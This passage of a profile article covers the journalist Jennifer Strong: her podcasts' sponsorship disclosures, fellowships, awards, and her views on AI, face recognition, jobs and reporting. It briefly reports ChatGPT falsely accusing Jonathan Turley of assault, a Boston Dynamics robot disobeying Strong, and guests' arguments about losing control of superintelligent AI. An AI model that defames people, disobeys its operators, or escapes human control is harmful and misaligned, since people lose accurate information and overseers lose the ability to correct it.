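On 14 January 2026, Strong ran an episode of *The Next Innovation* on *SHIFT*. This doesn't clearly break her rule, which was about events, and the guests were journalists rather than Irish executives. They were Jeff Wilser, a freelance writer; Charlotte Jee of MIT Technology Review; and Robert McMillan of the Journal, who had worked with Strong on *The Next Battlefield*. They discussed technology trends for the year ahead. In the episode notes, Strong said she anchored that show and credited Situation Room Studios, but she didn't mention Enterprise Ireland. Her rule is meant to let listeners trust that nobody has bought a place on the programme, and for that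 they would need to know who sponsored the episode.

She was more open three weeks later, on 4 February, when she released a conversation with the chief executives of Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, and IonQ, which makes quantum computers. It was taped in Davos, Switzerland, alongside the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Strong thanked three event sponsors by name. Her rule depends on whether any of them paid her, and that is unclear from the notes.

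### Fellowships

The Pulitzer Center made Strong an AI Accountability Fellow in 2023, around the time she lost her job. She told Reddy that the fellowship gave her grant money for reporting. It led directly to the documentary.

Her connection with Yale is less clear. PR Daily's speaker biography calls her "a recent Yale and Pulitzer Center Fellow" in the text and a former "Poynter and Pulitzer Fellow" in the heading. These are probably the same two fellowships, because Yale's Poynter Fellowship in Journalism brings reporters to the university to speak and meet students. If so, she probably visited Yale only briefly. The biography gives no date for the fellowship. It also says that Strong co-chaired a group at the United Nations' AI for Good summit on how newsrooms can prepare to cover AI.

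Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, has a profile of Strong on its website. The profile lists no title or dates for her, and its text largely matches the biography in the studio's press release, so it is not enough to show that she held a fellowship there.

### Counting the awards

Situation Room Studios and the Berkman Klein Center both credit Strong with "more than thirty" recognitions by awards juries, the largest total reported. Neither lists them. The number is plausible, because *In Machines We Trust* alone had 19 nominations by August 2023, but it almost certainly counts nominations and finalist places as well as wins. The studio's figure includes two medals from the Signal Awards, an annual podcast prize, in autumn 2023. The studio also calls *The Race to Superintelligence* "award-winning" without naming the award.

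The Pulitzer Center's profile lists six Webby nominations and three from the Podcast Academy, which runs the Ambies. Strong mentioned only two Ambie nominations when she described the summer of 2023 to Reddy, so the third may have come later.

Her biographies also list a bronze at the 2024 New York Festivals for one of her narrative podcasts about AI, without the podcast's title. The award was probably not for *The Race to Superintelligence*, since a biography published with its final part already included the bronze by the end of 2024, only weeks after the podcast came out. A late episode of *In Machines We Trust* or an early one of *SHIFT* is more likely.

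## Strong's stated views on AI and on reporting it

On her programmes, Strong mostly asks questions and leaves the opinions to her guests. She gave her own views mainly in three conversations: an episode of MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast, released over the winter of 2023–24; a February 2024 panel at New York Encounter, a cultural festival in Manhattan; and an interview with Dave Reddy, which Big Valley Marketing released that August. She was talking rather than writing, so some of her comparisons are loose.

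### Hammers and seat belts

Reddy borrowed the title of Strong's old show to ask whether people should trust AI. Strong replied, "should you trust a hammer?" She meant that AI is a tool that people can use with caution and accountability or use to "really mess stuff up".

The comparison makes whoever uses the tool responsible. That fits a police department that arrests a man on a face match alone, because the officers chose to skip the other checks. It fits hiring software less well. A carpenter can see what a hammer is doing, but an employer could not have known from the hiring test's English score what the software had measured, so the makers must be accountable as well as the users.

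Strong used a second comparison to explain where safety rules come from: "you need to drive to know that we need seat belts". People discover a technology's problems by using it, then adjust. She told Reddy that a failure doesn't necessarily make anyone a bad actor, but that people have to learn from what they find.

The history of seat belts is grimmer than the remark suggests. By the time the US government required belts in new cars, in 1968, about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. The belts protected later drivers but came too late for people who had already died, and learning from experience often has the same limit.

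Many of the harms Strong has reported fit that pattern. An employer can drop a biased hiring program and give the next applicants a fairer chance. Robert Williams can't undo his arrest, but Detroit's new rules may prevent similar ones. Other harms are harder to correct, such as when a company adds someone's face to its database, because people can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password.

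At New York Encounter, Strong described the case of the law professor Jonathan Turley, according to National Catholic Register's *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In 2023 ChatGPT falsely included him in a list of legal scholars who had sexually assaulted someone. He had only taught classes on the subject. Strong said he could not seem to free himself from the accusation, because a language model is not "a simple database" from which an engineer can delete an entry. She also said, without naming the study, that Microsoft researchers had spent seven months trying to make a model forget something and had not worked out how. A company can still filter a chatbot's later answers, but that doesn't correct what people already believe from earlier ones.

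The seat-belt comparison does not apply to a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast that superintelligent AI could destroy all humans within our lifetimes, and that countries should act together to stop it. Gregory Warner, the audio journalist who hosted NPR's *Rough Translation*, has spent years interviewing AI developers and their critics. He raised a similar doubt when he discussed with Info-Tech Research Group why "move fast and fix later" may not work for superintelligence.

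The philosopher David Thorstad offers a possible reply in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, where he disputes the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself until it far surpasses people. If he is right and progress is gradual, developers should first see dangerous behaviour in systems too weak to do lasting damage, and could fix it at that stage.

That would make Strong's comparison hold only if the lessons from weaker systems still applied to stronger ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks the leading companies' safety plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Seat belts are a fair comparison for biased software and wrongful arrests but a poor one for losing control of a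 superintelligent system, because the safety measures would have to work the first time. Strong was answering a general question about trust and did not apply the comparison to that case.

### Seeing it work

As a reporter, Strong doesn't accept that a technology works just because it is technically possible, which is why she got into the fighter plane. "I trust that it works because somebody shows me it works," she told MIT Sloan Management Review. She calls herself "a curious cynic" and thinks her lack of a technical degree helps, since she has no pride to lose by asking for an explanation.

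She applies the rule to pessimists too. The researchers who expected masks to defeat face recognition in 2020 had technical reasons to. Strong didn't have those reasons in mind, so she could simply observe that the software soon worked on masked faces. One working system is enough to disprove the claim that something can't be done, but not to establish how often the system fails, and Strong gave no accuracy figures.

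Strong's own reporting came into question in Rwanda in 2023, when she met women whose face recognition systems, she said, worked on dark skin. She said women hold many leading positions there because so many men died in the genocide. She told Reddy the visit was "a big full circle moment" and that there was now a lot more to say about the technology.

If the systems worked as well as she thought, the visit showed that face recognition can work well for people with dark skin, and that developers can correct the earlier failures.

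But one visit isn't enough to establish an error rate. The builders choose what a visitor sees, and mistakes may be too rare to turn up while she is there. Software that misidentified one person in 100 would make no errors in 20 demonstrations about 82% of the time. In a city of 100,000 people, it would still misidentify about 1,000. She also couldn't learn from the visit whether American police were using better software than before. To find that out, somebody would have to run the same products on large sets of photographs of different groups, taken in realistic conditions, and compare the errors.

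Failure is therefore easier to demonstrate than reliability. A few minutes of German were enough to discredit an English score, but an afternoon of good results in Kigali could not show that a face recognition system was reliable. Strong's earlier reports may have been right about the products they covered and wrong only about the technology in general.

### Systems in use over predictions

Strong is wary of forecasts. She told Reddy that anyone can make any claim about the future, and "you can't really argue with them because it hasn't happened yet". But a reporter can compare how people use a system today with what its seller promised. When the chief executive in her hiring story told her that employers were happy with their hires, she wondered whether those hires spoke English.

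She held much the same view at MIT Technology Review. She told MetaPod that automation was spreading and "we're not really aware that things are changing". When Sam Ransbotham, a host of the MIT Sloan Management Review podcast, told her that the "boring corners" of AI, such as recommendation software, deserved more attention than impressive robots, she said she completely agreed. When she joined *The Next Innovation*, she said in Situation Room Studios' announcement that she could see "no higher calling" than exploring how technology will affect "our jobs and families".

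This is a sound rule for a journalist whose guests often have something to sell. Strong overstates it, though, when she says nobody can argue with a prediction. A reporter can ask what a forecast assumes and how the forecaster's earlier ones turned out. Waiting until a system is in use can also leave too little time to regulate it. By her own account, face recognition went from supposedly useless on masked people to working on them in about three months, much less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

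### Radiologists and junior writers

Strong reminded Reddy that people had once advised against studying radiology because AI would soon take the jobs. (Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known version of that advice in 2016.) She said the world instead ended up with a shortage of radiologists. In her view, AI had improved the reading of scans because computer vision picks up things that human eyes miss, but the work still needed a person. She allowed that this might change and added, "I'm not writing us off yet."

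She gave no figures for the shortage or the improvement. A shortage shows that hospitals still want radiologists, but AI may still be reducing how many they need, since the number of scans may have grown faster than the time saved on each one. Radiologists also do more than read scans, so software that takes over one task threatens them less than someone paid only for that task.

Six months earlier, at New York Encounter, Strong and Jon Stokes, a co-founder of Symbolic AI, which makes tools for writers and publishers, had agreed that generative AI would lead to job losses. According to National Catholic Register, they thought senior people were safe for now, but that AI was already replacing junior writers who pick out the highlights of speeches and press releases. So when Strong told Reddy that she didn't think "we are going to all suddenly be replaced", she was not denying that some people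 would lose their work.

Evidence from 2026 so far supports both halves of that view. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not account for the whole gap.

Another of her remarks has aged less well. In 2024 she told Reddy she had spent enough time with AI to know the ways it was "still pretty stupid", but she didn't list them. By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Strong described agents as "doing more work, more quickly and in more places" in the notes to SHIFT's *What Does It Mean if AI Agents Turn Marxist?* (2026).

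Strong still points out AI's weaknesses. In November 2025, she introduced an interview with the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus by noting that self-driving cars and power grids can't tolerate the mistakes common in "today's statistics based AI". The following January, she wrote that people were mostly still figuring out how to make agents work where the stakes are high. *SHIFT* has clearly turned towards agents, but these brief introductions don't show that Strong has changed her mind about AI.

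### What journalists owe their audience

"We are all AI journalists now," Strong told Reddy, whether the beat is health care, cars or supply chains. She included people who work in communications, and asked both groups to question how they do their jobs. Covering AI on every beat makes practical sense because a health reporter, for example, is better placed than an AI specialist to find out why hospitals are short of radiologists.

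Strong also believes that journalists must never send guests their questions in advance. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that doing so is "actually an ethics violation", because a reporter wants an honest reaction, not a prepared one. Not every newsroom is that strict, but the only guest on *SHIFT* is often an executive, and unrehearsed answers are one of the few ways listeners can judge what that guest says.

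She worries about where the next generation of reporters will learn such habits. At New York Encounter, Stokes pointed out that beginners improve by doing the low-level writing that AI takes over. Strong asked how anyone becomes an investigative reporter without a newsroom, a mentor and on-the-job training, National Catholic Register reported. She had learned at WAMU partly by listening to experienced colleagues argue on the phone.

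AI's errors also create work for the people who remain. Strong said people had turned to AI to find patterns in large amounts of data because they are not very good at it themselves. Now they have to search its output for mistakes.

Still, she describes herself as an optimist. She is concerned about disinformation but hopeful about some of the tools for fighting it. She explained her optimism with an idea she credited to a late colleague, apparently the television anchor Jim Lehrer, that journalists would do something else if they didn't believe people can fix a problem once they understand it.

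### Who gets to decide

Strong told Reddy that the future should not be a matter of "a couple of people getting to decide" for everybody else. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that people need a baseline understanding of AI to take an active part in society over the next five or ten years, and that giving them that understanding is one of her reasons for doing the job.

She cited the 2023 strike by Hollywood screenwriters as an example of people having a say. As she described it, the writers refused to let studios hand them a machine's first draft and pay them less to make it good. She expected more people to ask of a technology "what's the purpose and who does it serve", according to National Catholic Register.

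But the writers had a union as well as understanding, and they could stop work. A job applicant may know that software rejected them and still have no way to object. An informed public needs some means of acting on what it knows, such as a contract, a regulator or a vote, and Strong has not said which she would choose.

### Alignment, extinction and the law

In her interviews and her notes to *SHIFT*, Strong takes no position on how to solve the alignment problem, on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or on any particular AI law. She may have said more on air. Her documentary covers existential fears, but she doesn't estimate the danger in her summary of it.

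Strong came closest to discussing the alignment problem when she told MIT Sloan Management Review about a Boston Dynamics robot that had disobeyed her. She thought about it for days. People will sometimes ask a robot to do something unsafe, she said, and a robot that helps an elderly person must not hurt them. This implies that a good machine should sometimes refuse an order. She did not say who should decide when it should refuse, which is much of the difficulty.

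On *SHIFT*, the firm opinions on these subjects come from Strong's guests, such as Gabriele Mazzini on the EU's AI Act. In the 2026 episode *AI Ethics Needs a Nightmare, Not a North Star*, she asked whether AI agents had broken the usual approach to responsible AI, which rests on values such as fairness and transparency. Her guest, the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, had written a book proposing an alternative.

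Strong was blunter about elections. On 4 November 2026, the day after the US midterms, she reran an interview with Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist who campaigns for voting by phone. "Voting in America is still needlessly hard," she wrote. She then presented the case for voting by phone as "his argument".
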